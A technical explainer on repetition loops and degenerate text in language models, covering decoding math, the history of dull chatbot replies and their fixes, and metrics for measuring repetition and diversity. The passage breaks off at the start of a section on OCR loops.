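# Repetition loops and degenerate output in language model generation

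## How a language model writes, and how its output goes wrong

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text one small piece at a time. Partway through a long answer, it may start repeating the same sentence, fall back on phrases that would fit any conversation, or produce ungrammatical nonsense. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) used the word "degeneration" for output that is "bland, incoherent, or gets stuck in repetitive loops", and this is still the usual term.

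Language models still fall into repetition loops. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, ran two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with their developers' recommended settings. Prompts for ordinary prose produced loops in 0% of Qwen's outputs and 7% of Llama's. Prompts for structured text, such as tables, logs and data records, produced loops in 21% of Qwen's outputs and 16% of Llama's. Chen and Wang counted a loop only when a span of at least four tokens occurred five or more times in a row and the repetitions together covered at least 60 tokens, so these figures exclude milder repetition.

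### From text to the next token

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and every model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often tens of thousands. At each step the model takes its context, meaning the prompt plus whatever it has written so far, and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

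p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the user or developer sets.

Suppose the context is "The harbour closed because of the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "storm" with logit 2, "ice" with logit 1 and "strike" with logit 0. At temperature T = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "storm" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.665. Setting T to 0.5 doubles every logit before the exponential, which widens the gaps between them, and setting T to 2 halves every logit, which narrows the gaps.

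| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| storm | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| ice | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| strike | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

Changing the temperature T doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability, and every token keeps a nonzero probability at any positive T. But as T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top-ranked token, "storm".

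As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) emphasizes, the model outputs only this probability distribution over the vocabulary, and picking a word from it is a separate decision problem. The procedure for picking is called the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It involves no chance, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the same prompt gives the same text only if the weights, the settings and the numerical environment also stay fixed. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at T = 1 "ice" follows about one time in four. Many systems cut off the improbable tokens first. Nucleus sampling, for instance, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen p.

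The model adds the chosen token to the context and computes the next one from the longer text. This feedback is the part of the procedure that matters most for degeneration. If the model draws "ice", every later token depends on a harbour closed by ice instead of by a storm, and no later step revises that choice. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka notes that the procedure includes no check for repetition across a paragraph. He adds that training does little to prepare a model for its own mistakes, because it learns to predict the next token of texts from a dataset but in use continues from its own earlier choices, and one weak choice can lead to a context that rarely occurred in the training data. A repeated phrase is such a choice, and it also makes its own next repetition more probable, an effect known as self-reinforcement.

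Generation normally stops when the model emits a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a maximum length (*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, 2026). The decoding method selects the end token like any other token in the vocabulary, so greedy decoding selects it only when it has the highest probability. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) groups greedy decoding with nucleus sampling because both consider only a set of highly probable tokens at each step. If the end token falls outside that set, the model cannot emit it at that step. The maximum length often comes from the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. Some systems stop when the window is full, while others continue by dropping the oldest token each time they add a new one.

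Three kinds of model use this procedure. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and converse. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping became less severe as models grew and instruction-tuning data improved, then became severe again with reasoning models.

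### The kinds of failure

In a mechanical loop, the same words or actions repeat almost unchanged, with no exit. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) show a clear example in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They gave a model trained on Wikipedia articles a passage about a lunar crater and decoded greedily. The model wrote one new sentence about the crater's age, then repeated "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" until the end of the sample. A program that keeps issuing the same failing command is also in a mechanical loop.

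A semantic loop restates one step or idea in different words without making progress: "Let me check the total again. I should verify the sum once more. Before answering, I will re-add the figures." A rule that forbids any exact run of words from recurring stops the crater sentence from repeating but, as Raschka points out, can leave semantic repetition untouched. The line between exact and semantic loops is not sharp. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a "soft loop" in which a list continues in the correct format while entry after entry collapses to the same answer.

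Bland output is grammatical and relevant to almost anything but conveys no information, as in "That's a great question, and it depends on many factors." Gibberish and repetition loops can come from the same model and prompt when only the decoding method changes. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge." Beam search, which extends several highly probable continuations in parallel, repeated the name of a Mexican university endlessly. Trying to fix loops only by adding randomness therefore risks producing gibberish instead.

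Topic drift occurs when a text gradually loses its connection to the starting subject. For example, a story might open with a lighthouse keeper's missing logbook, move to the storm that night, then to shipping insurance, and end as advice on choosing an insurer. Each sentence follows reasonably from the one before it, so drift is hard to catch at any single step. Fixation occurs when a model keeps returning to one subject or goal, whatever the situation calls for. An assistant planning a wedding might turn the seating, the music and the menu each into a discussion of parking, or a travel agent program might keep trying to book a sold-out hotel after the customer has asked for another. The wording may be different every time. Fixation happens within a single run, while thematic convergence is the term for many separate runs ending on the same subject or tone.

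### Fixed points, cycles and attractors

Some terms for describing loops come from the study of dynamical systems, which describes a process by its state and a rule that takes each state to the next. For example, a toy greedy decoder might have two tokens, a and b, and use a window of the last two tokens as its state. It writes b after *aa*, b after *ab*, a after *bb*, and a after *ba*. Starting from *aa*, the text runs a a b b a a b b and so on. The window passes through *aa*, *ab*, *bb* and *ba* before returning to *aa*, which is a cycle with a period of four steps. If the decoder instead writes b after *bb*, that window leads to itself and the text repeats b forever. The window *bb* is then a fixed point. It is also an attractor, a state or cycle that a process moves towards from many starting points and tends to stay in, because the other three windows all lead to it.

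Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, observed small cycles of this sort in real models by having them paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 50 rounds. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama-3.1-8B, given the same first sentence, never returned to it and alternated between one sentence in which a story "commences" and another in which a narrative "begins". Sampling delayed exact repeats, often beyond the 50th round. Each round was a fresh call that received only the latest sentence, so that sentence was the whole state, whereas ordinary generation keeps the earlier copies in the context.

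These terms apply more loosely to sampling, because generation can eventually leave any context if every token keeps some probability. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) treats a loop as a small set of contexts that generation enters and then stays in, and separates the chance of entering from the chance of staying. A loop can last long enough to seem permanent. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) trained a tiny model with two tokens and a window of three, and computed how many steps it needed to settle into its long-run frequencies regardless of its starting point. It needed about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1, and at 0.2 it had not settled after a million. Chen and Wang sampled from the full vocabulary at temperature 0.6, so every step offered a way out of a loop, but 53 of 360 structured outputs from Qwen3-4B and 40 of 360 from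 Llama-3.1-8B still looped until they hit the limit of 3,000 tokens.

### Why a greedy decoder must cycle, and why that explains little

Greedy decoding over a sliding window provably ends in repetition unless the model produces the end token first. Suppose the vocabulary has V tokens and the window is already full with k of them, so there are V^k possible windows. Because the weights are fixed and greedy decoding involves no randomness, each window determines the next token. Dropping the oldest token and adding the new one gives the next window, so each window also determines the one after it. After V^k steps, generation has passed through V^k + 1 windows, so at least two of them, at step s and a later step t, must be identical. The text after step t therefore copies the text after step s and repeats forever with a period of at most t − s tokens.

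In *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, Pakniyat (2026) proves a version that also covers shorter contexts, and concludes that looping under greedy decoding is "a direct consequence" of deterministic equations on a finite state space. The proof is sound, but it does not explain the loops that people see.

A decoder that was merely deterministic and finite would, for all practical purposes, never loop, because the number of possible windows is so large. Pakniyat's own example, the smallest GPT-2, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which gives 50,257¹⁰²⁴ windows, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁴. A machine writing a billion tokens a second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10²⁷ tokens. The number of windows is only an upper bound on the steps before a window repeats, but if one assigned a next token to every window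 at random, the first repeat would still typically take about 10²⁴⁰⁷ steps, near the square root of the total.

The argument also doesn't apply to a context that is still growing, because a context that gains a token at every step never equals an earlier one. A greedy decoder that never lost a token could in principle write ab, then abb, then abbb, and so on without ever becoming periodic. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) considers decoding in which the text outgrows the window while new tokens go on the end of the whole string. The state is then a string with no maximum length, so the number of possible states is infinite. Most observed loops occur while the context is still growing. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the model added 200 tokens to a starting text of 50, well within its limit of 1,536, so the window had not begun to slide when the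 model started repeating the crater sentence.

Measured loops also start early and are short. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) define a repetition cycle of length n as output in which, from some position on, each token equals the token n places later. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences after 50 characters each and had Pythia-1.4b, a base model, continue them greedily. The model fell into repetition in 82% of cases. Their main experiments ran to at most 300 tokens, and the cycles averaged about 25 tokens. Their count includes cycles that repeated only twice, so not every case is a long loop, but this hardly changes how far the measurements are from 10⁴⁸¹⁴.

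In a real loop, the context usually keeps changing instead of returning to an earlier state. The context with three copies of the crater sentence differs from the context with four, yet the network ranks the same next word first for both. It cannot have learned each case separately. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, Zekri and colleagues count about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions between contexts, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. The cause must therefore lie in what networks learn from human writing in general, and in why this so often leads them to rank another copy of the last sentence first.

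## 2015 to 2018: chatbots that gave the same dull replies

Early neural chatbots repeated themselves mostly from one exchange to the next, giving the same stock reply to unrelated messages. Vinyals and Le (2015) described one of the first in *A Neural Conversational Model*. It was a sequence-to-sequence model, in which a recurrent neural network reads the message one token at a time while updating a running summary, then writes a reply from that summary. The two Google researchers trained it on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, treating each line as the reply to the line before it. The subtitles didn't show who was speaking, so some of these "replies" were the same character continuing to speak.

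The model could answer simple questions about the colour of the sky or the number of legs on a cat. But when a user kept asking about morality, its answers included "i don't know what ethics is", "i don't know how to tell you" and "i don't know". Vinyals and Le acknowledged that its answers were short and sometimes unsatisfying. They also called next-sentence prediction "the wrong objective function", because people converse to exchange information and usually have aims beyond the next line.

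Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a similar model on subtitles. Its top-ranked reply to "What is your name?", "How old are you?" and "What are you doing?" was "I don't know" each time. Specific answers such as "My name is Robert" were among the candidates but ranked much lower. Only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know", yet that reply and three other stock phrases, including "Oh my god", made up 32% of the model's output.

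### Why the most probable reply is a dull one

These chatbots looked for the reply T with the highest P(T|S), its probability given the message S. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) illustrate the problem with this in *Data Distillation for Controlling Specificity in Dialogue Generation*, using an example about fruit. Suppose a model gives apple a probability of 0.3, orange 0.25, and blueberry, blackberry and raspberry 0.15 each. Picking the most probable fruit always gives apple, even though the berries together have a probability of 0.45.

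There are thousands of ways to answer "What did you do today?" with a real event, and they divide the probability among themselves. "Not much" fits almost any day, so it is more probable than any one of those specific answers. Even a model with perfect estimates of how people reply would therefore rank a stock phrase first.

Sampling would have produced berries 45% of the time. Li and colleagues considered sampling in 2015 but decided to look for a better objective, "rather than cope with an inadequate one and add noise to it".

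### Maximum mutual information

Their objective was maximum mutual information, which speech recognition researchers had used since the 1980s. It scores a reply by how strongly the message and the reply depend on each other:

log [P(S,T) / (P(S) P(T))] = log P(T|S) − log P(T)

The two sides are equal because P(S,T) = P(T|S) P(S). P(T) is the probability of the reply when the message is unknown, so a phrase that people use everywhere loses most of its advantage. Li and colleagues added a weight λ to control the size of the penalty:

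score(T) = log P(T|S) − λ log P(T)

Bayes' rule gives a second form. It states that P(T) = P(T|S) P(S) / P(S|T), or in logarithms:

log P(T) = log P(T|S) + log P(S) − log P(S|T)

Putting this into the score gives:

score(T) = (1 − λ) log P(T|S) + λ log P(S|T) − λ log P(S)

The message is the same for every candidate reply, so the last term doesn't affect the ranking and drops out. The remaining score is a weighted sum of how well the message predicts the reply and how well the reply predicts the message.

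Take λ = 0.5, natural logarithms and two invented replies:

| Reply | P(T\|S) | P(T) | log P(T\|S) | −0.5 log P(T) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.02 | 0.02 | −3.91 | +1.96 | −1.96 |
| Specific | 0.008 | 0.0005 | −4.83 | +3.80 | −1.03 |

The generic reply is 2.5 times as probable as the specific one under P(T|S), but the specific one ranks higher on the new score. The generic reply is equally probable after any message, so it carries no information about what the other person wrote. The specific reply is 16 times as probable after this message as it is in general. The generic reply ranks higher on the new score only when λ is below about 0.25.

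The two forms agree exactly only if all the probabilities come from one consistent model, but Li and colleagues had to estimate them with separate networks. The first form penalizes replies with a high P(T), which includes fluent sentences as well as dull ones, so it could select ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest. The second form uses P(S|T), which can't be calculated until the reply is complete, so they first generated a long list of candidates with beam search, keeping 200 partial replies at each step. They then reranked the list with a network that predicted messages from replies.

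They tested both forms on Twitter conversations and film dialogue. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with human replies, and distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of words.

| Data | Method | BLEU | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Highest P(T\|S) | 4.31 | 0.107 |
| Twitter | First form | 4.86 | 0.175 |
| Twitter | Second form | 5.22 | 0.270 |
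| Film dialogue | Highest P(T\|S) | 1.28 | 0.014 |
| Film dialogue | First form | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| Film dialogue | Second form | 1.44 | 0.030 |

The second form did worse on film dialogue, probably because reranking can't help when every candidate reply is dull. Human judges compared replies to 1,000 Twitter messages and modestly preferred the second form to the standard method (mean gain 0.11, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). The judges had been told to favour specific replies, so this result partly reflects their instructions. They also preferred the second form to an older statistical translation system with a higher distinct-2 of 0.351, so varied wording alone did not determine their preference. Specific replies did not always make sense. For example, the first form answered "I'm losing my grip" with "I'm the only one in the world."

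Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, objected that the method needed a second network and a very wide search. They suspected that dull replies had another cause, the model's over-confidence in its predictions. In the generic replies they plotted, the probability of the top token kept rising as the reply went on, and one of the models began to repeat itself. They proposed penalizing over-confident predictions during training but did not test the idea.

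### Two chatbots talking to each other

Mutual information scores each reply without accounting for how the conversation continues. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) let two simulated agents talk to each other using the mutual information model. In one conversation, an agent said it was going to the restroom, the other replied "See you later", and both then repeated that line. In another, "I don't know what you are talking about" alternated with "You don't know what you are saying". Each agent received only the other's last line, so the first conversation had reached a fixed point and the second a two-turn cycle.

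Li and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. They gave each turn *a* three rewards:

- Ease of answering: r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/Nₛ) log P(s|a). The sum runs over eight dull replies s, such as "I have no idea", and Nₛ is the number of tokens in s. The reward is high when *a* is unlikely to draw a dull answer.
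- Information flow: r₂ = −log cos(h, h′). Here h and h′ are the lists of numbers with which the network represents two consecutive turns by the same agent. The reward is high when the turns differ in meaning.
- Semantic coherence: r₃ = (1/Nₐ) log P(a|p,q) + (1/N_q) log P(q|a). Here p and q are the two previous turns, q being the more recent, and Nₐ and N_q are the lengths of *a* and q. This is a form of mutual information, and it discourages nonsense that would earn the other two rewards.

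The total reward was 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃. Training started from the mutual information model and used simulated conversations, which were two turns long at first and grew to at most five.

Across 1,000 opening messages, the average conversation lasted 2.68 turns with the standard model, 3.40 with mutual information and 4.48 after reinforcement learning. But Li and colleagues counted a conversation as over when an agent used one of eight listed dull phrases, or when two consecutive turns by one agent shared more than 80% of their words. The first two rewards discouraged almost exactly these events, so they were likely to lengthen conversations somewhat.

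Human ratings are better evidence. Judges compared the new model with the mutual information model in three ways:

| Comparison | New model better | New model worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Ease of answering a single reply | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The training therefore improved whole conversations much more than individual replies, but it did not remove the loops. In one simulation, the agents cycled endlessly through "Daniel", "How old are you?" and "Twelve. What's your name?". Because the two agents took turns saying these three lines, neither used the same line in two consecutive turns of its own, so the information flow reward did not penalize the repetition. Both conversations that Li and colleagues printed to illustrate the improvement also reached "I don't know what you are talking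 about" within seven turns.

### Removing stock replies from the training data

Other researchers looked for the cause in the conversation data. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, suspected that the dull replies came from messages with many equally plausible answers. When they created a similar situation in a machine translation system, it also began to write short and less meaningful sentences. This is good evidence that the data can cause the problem.

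The reverse pattern also occurs, with one reply following many different messages. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, measured this with entropy:

H(t) = −Σ p(s|t) log₂ p(s|t)

Here p(s|t) is the share of reply t's occurrences that follow message s. A reply that always follows the same message has an entropy of 0, and a reply that follows four messages equally often has an entropy of 2. Csaky and colleagues removed every pair whose reply had an entropy above 1 from a set of everyday conversations, about 7% of the data. The retrained model improved on 16 of 17 automatic measures, and its average reply grew from 8.6 to 10.9 words. Distinct-2 rose only from 0.149 to 0.150. The evidence for better conversation is weak, because they ran no human evaluation and noted that many of their measures kept improving long after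 the model began to overfit.

In their 2017 study, Li and colleagues repeated the filtering in rounds. They trained a model, had it write a million replies, removed the training examples closest to its most common ones, and trained a new model on the rest. In the first round, "i don't know what you are talking about" accounted for 145,575 of the million replies. The next three rounds each had a new favourite:

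| Round | Most common reply | Count per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "i don't know what you are talking about" | 145,575 |
| 2 | "i'm not in the mood" | 54,227 |
| 3 | "i'm not an idiot" | 41,139 |
| 4 | "i'm not from around here" | 30,378 |

This matches the fruit example, where removing the apples makes orange the most probable. The top phrase did become less dominant, and judges preferred the second model's replies to the first's in 62% of comparisons. Later models gave riskier replies. When asked what had caused an explosion, the first model replied "i have no idea", while the seventh attributed it to "a meteor disturbance". A dull answer is sometimes the right one, so Li and colleagues trained another network to choose which model should answer each message.

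A cruder filter drops short replies. *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction* (2018) compared this with dropping the same number of the least specific replies, about half the data in each case. It found that filtering by specificity gave better and more informative answers.

### Why the problem receded around 2020

Some of the early dullness may have come from poor tuning. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020) checked whether models gave "I don't know" a higher probability than the reply that had followed each message in training. Reasonable baseline models did so most of the time. With better training settings, models did so less than 5% of the time.

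Larger models also helped. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of conversation. Human judges rated whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second question was necessary because a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" was rated sensible 70% of the time, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. None of the trivial program's replies were rated specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's.

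Across versions of Meena with the same decoding method, the specificity of replies correlated strongly with how well the model predicted unseen conversations. This supports the idea that better models are part of the solution to dull replies, though the versions differed in more than size. Adiwardana and colleagues had also removed any message that appeared more than 100 times in the training data, so their approach still included data filtering.

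Minimum reply lengths countered beam search's bias toward short replies, which arises because every extra token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below one. A three-token reply with probability 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.125, while a ten-token reply with probability 0.7 per token has 0.028. *EVA2.0* (2022), which describes a Chinese chatbot, links this bias to generic responses and sets the end token's probability to zero until the reply reaches a minimum length. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) used the same rule, on the reasoning that longer replies could carry more information and be less dull.

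Meena relied on sampling, which Li and colleagues had rejected in 2015. It drew 20 complete replies at temperature 0.88 and kept the most probable one. Meena could still give a stock reply, but only if that reply was among the 20. At temperature 1, a reply with a probability of 0.02 has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing in 20 draws.

Adiwardana and colleagues compared this method with beam search on the question "Why do you like the ocean?" Seven of the ten beam search replies were variants of "I don't like the ocean, I love the ocean", and the other three asked "Why don't you like the ocean?" The sampled replies mentioned snorkelling, a childhood in the desert and a degree in marine biology. Yet the model gave the beam search replies higher log-probability scores, between −1.70 and −3.31, while the highest-scoring sampled reply got −12.98.

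## 2016 to 2026: how repetition and diversity are measured

Li and colleagues' distinct-2 scores for chatbots were an early attempt to measure dull output. Researchers have since added many other measures, which often disagree because some measure repetition within a text, some measure similarity among a set of texts, and others measure how much a text or set of texts differs from what people write.

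### Repetition within one text

Here are two invented passages of 16 words each:

- Looping: "The ferry was late. The ferry was late. The ferry was late. The ferry was late."
- Normal: "The ferry was late because the fog was thick, so the ferry waited outside the harbour."

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n extends distinct-2 to n-grams of any length:

distinct-n = different n-grams / total words

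Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, instead calculated the share of n-grams that are duplicates, and averaged it over all the texts a model had written:

seq-rep-n = 1 − (different n-grams / total n-grams)

*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) expresses the same quantity as a percentage, rep-n, and combines three values of n into one diversity score:

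diversity = (1 − rep-2/100) × (1 − rep-3/100) × (1 − rep-4/100)

Each passage has 15 word pairs if capitals and punctuation are ignored. The looping passage has only 4 distinct pairs, while the normal one has 14 because "the ferry" occurs twice.

| Measure | Looping | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| distinct-1 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 11/16 = 0.69 |
| distinct-2 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 14/16 = 0.88 |
| seq-rep-2 | 1 − 4/15 = 0.73 | 1 − 14/15 = 0.07 |
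| seq-rep-4 | 1 − 4/13 = 0.69 | 1 − 13/13 = 0 |
| diversity | 0.02 | 0.93 |

Longer n-grams separate loops from ordinary writing much better than single words do, because people often reuse single words. In the Wikipedia text that Welleck and colleagues studied, 49% of words had already occurred in the previous 128, compared with 62% of their model's top predictions. But seq-rep-4, which measures repeated 4-grams, was more than 70 times as high for the model's greedy continuations (0.442) as for human ones (0.006).

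Distinct-n also falls as a text gets longer, since common words keep recurring while the total keeps growing. Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words so as not to favour long replies, but this overcorrects. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) found a roughly linear decline with length across several collections of conversations. It proposed dividing the number of different words, N, by the number one would expect from random draws:

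EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

EAD stands for expectation-adjusted distinct, V is the vocabulary size and C is the length of the text in words. A random draw misses a given word with probability (V − 1)/V, so the square bracket is the chance that the word appears at least once in C draws. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a random text of 100 words would contain 99.5 different words on average, and one of 10,000 words would contain 6,321. Plain distinct-1 would therefore fall from 0.995 to 0.632 because of length alone, while EAD would be 1 for both texts. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses EAD to correct for this effect. The correction is approximate because it assumes that every word is equally likely, whereas "the" is far more common than "harbour" in real texts.

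Compression provides a measure that doesn't require choosing n. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier copy. After the first 20 characters of the looping passage, the other 59 can be stored as a single instruction to copy from 20 characters back. The longest string that recurs in the normal passage is "he ferry wa". *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses this definition:

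compression ratio = uncompressed length / compressed length

When the compression ratio is the uncompressed length divided by the compressed length, a higher ratio means more redundancy. In *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop*, van Strien (2026) divides the compressed length by the uncompressed length instead, so a lower ratio means more redundancy. His value of 0.116 for one looping text would be 8.6 under the first definition.

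### Sameness across texts

A model that answered every prompt with the normal ferry sentence would have a seq-rep-4 of zero. Self-BLEU detects this kind of sameness. It is based on BLEU, the score from the chatbot experiments, which has this formula:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in the reference texts, and BP is a penalty for being shorter than they are. Self-BLEU uses a model's own outputs as the references. For M texts:

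Self-BLEU = (1/M) Σᵢ BLEU(xᵢ, all the other texts)

A hundred copies of "The ferry was late" have a Self-BLEU of 1. If one text repeats that sentence and another repeats "My soup is cold", their Self-BLEU is 0 because they share no words, even though both texts are useless. Human writing scored 0.31 when Holtzman and colleagues compared each of 1,000 texts with 4,999 others, so the ideal value isn't 0 either.

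When distinct-n is calculated over many texts at once, it combines repetition within each text with repetition across texts. Li and colleagues' standard model had a distinct-1 of 0.0056 on film dialogue. Even a ten-word reply that used one word ten times would have a distinct-1 of 0.1, so the model's score mostly reflects the same words recurring across thousands of replies.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared many of these scores and found that compression ratios capture much the same information as slower measures of n-gram overlap. It recommends reporting compression ratios, the self-repetition of long n-grams, and Self-BLEU together, because they correlate only weakly with one another.

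### Distance from human writing

Several measures compare generated text with human text directly. The Zipf coefficient s describes how quickly word frequency falls with rank:

f(r) ∝ r^(−s)

Here f(r) is the frequency of the r-th most common word. When s is 1, the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, and the tenth occurs a tenth as often. A higher s means the text relies more on its most common words. The coefficient can miss loops. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests, it was 0.93 for human text and 0.94 for beam search, although 28.94% of the beam search texts ended in a loop. It depends only on word counts, so shuffling the words in a text would leave it unchanged.

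Perplexity measures how predictable a model finds a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

If a model gives every word in a text a probability of 0.1, the text's perplexity is 10. Suppose a passage repeats "The ferry was late" four times, and the model gives each word a probability of 0.1 in the first copy, 0.5 in the second, 0.9 in the third and 0.98 in the fourth. The perplexity of the whole passage is only 2.2. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.38 for human text and 1.50 for greedy output, and argued that generated text should have a perplexity close to the human value. A much lower value suggests loops, and a much higher one suggests incoherence.

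This use of perplexity is easy to confuse with the more common one, which measures how well a model predicts human text and where lower is better. The common measure is a poor indicator of looping. When Welleck and colleagues trained a model further to avoid repeating itself, the seq-rep-4 of its greedy output fell from 0.442 to 0.137, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed, from 25.64 to 25.42.

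MAUVE compares two whole distributions, P for human texts and Q for the model's texts. In practice, a program converts each text into a list of numbers with a language model such as GPT-2, sorts the lists into groups, and compares how often human and generated texts fall into each group. As *GUARD* (2025) explains, there are two kinds of error: the model may write things people wouldn't, or fail to write things they would. MAUVE measures both with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

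KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

This is infinite if people write any kind of text that the model never produces. MAUVE therefore compares P and Q with a mixture of the two:

R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1

Suppose half of human texts (P) are news and half are stories, while the model (Q) writes only news. KL(P‖Q) is infinite, but with λ = 0.5 the mixture R_λ is 75% news and 25% stories, and KL(P‖R_λ) is 0.14. Varying λ traces a curve through the points (exp(−c·KL(Q‖R_λ)), exp(−c·KL(P‖R_λ))), where c is a fixed scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under this curve, and it is higher when P and Q are closer.

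The score depends heavily on the choice of human texts. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) compared Wikipedia articles with stories, dialogue and structured text generated by several decoding methods, and every method scored between 0.062 and 0.095. The low scores mostly reflect the difference in genre, so only the ranking of the methods is informative. Even a ranking can differ from human preferences. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) discusses a case in which contrastive search scored lower than nucleus sampling although human judges rated its text higher. Contrastive search always picks from a handful of probable tokens, and it probably scored lower because it rarely produced the surprising words that people sometimes use.

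### Rules for declaring a loop

All these scores are continuous, but counting how often a model loops requires a yes-or-no rule. Holtzman and colleagues looked for a phrase of at least two tokens that occurred three or more times in a row at the end of a text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* counts a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens occurs at least 20 times anywhere in it. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026), by the small-model developer Liquid AI, requires at least four repeats covering at least 60 characters. Van Strien's rule applies only to texts of 3,000 characters or more and flags a text if its last 500 bytes compress to less than 30% of their original size.

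The last column below shows how many consecutive copies of "The ferry was late." it would take to meet each rule, including the first copy and treating each word as one token.

| Rule | What it looks for | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Holtzman and colleagues | Phrase occurring 3 times at the end | 3 |
| Liquid AI | 4 repeats covering 60 characters | 4 |
| *Wait, Wait, Wait...* | Same 30 tokens occurring 20 times | 27 |
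| van Strien | Highly compressible last 500 bytes | about 150 |

Loosening a rule for detecting loops catches shorter loops but also flags legitimate repetition. When *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* relaxed its rule to 10 tokens occurring 10 times, the share of responses flagged as looping from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the newly flagged responses that the researchers inspected were false positives, such as a solution that kept using the same mathematical expression. The loose rule also reduced the measured difference between QwQ-32B and the small model R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was flagged 19 times as often under the strict rule (76% against 4%) but less than twice as often under the loose one (89% against 49%). Smaller changes to the strict rule, such as requiring 20 tokens instead of 30, made little difference.

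Loop rates also depend on the prompts. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) tested models on LoopBench, a set of prompts designed to cause loops. The base model Qwen3-14B looped on 20.76% of them, compared with at most 3.33% on two standard sets of difficult questions. The paper counts loops of numbers separately from loops of statements. Almost all of Qwen3-14B's loops were numerical, whereas statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models, so one combined rate would have hidden the difference.

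### Loops in document transcription

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns images of pages into text, and many recent OCR systems are language models that also take images as input. These systems can still loop, even though the page determines what they should write, because they generate one token at a time and a blank page has no text to copy.

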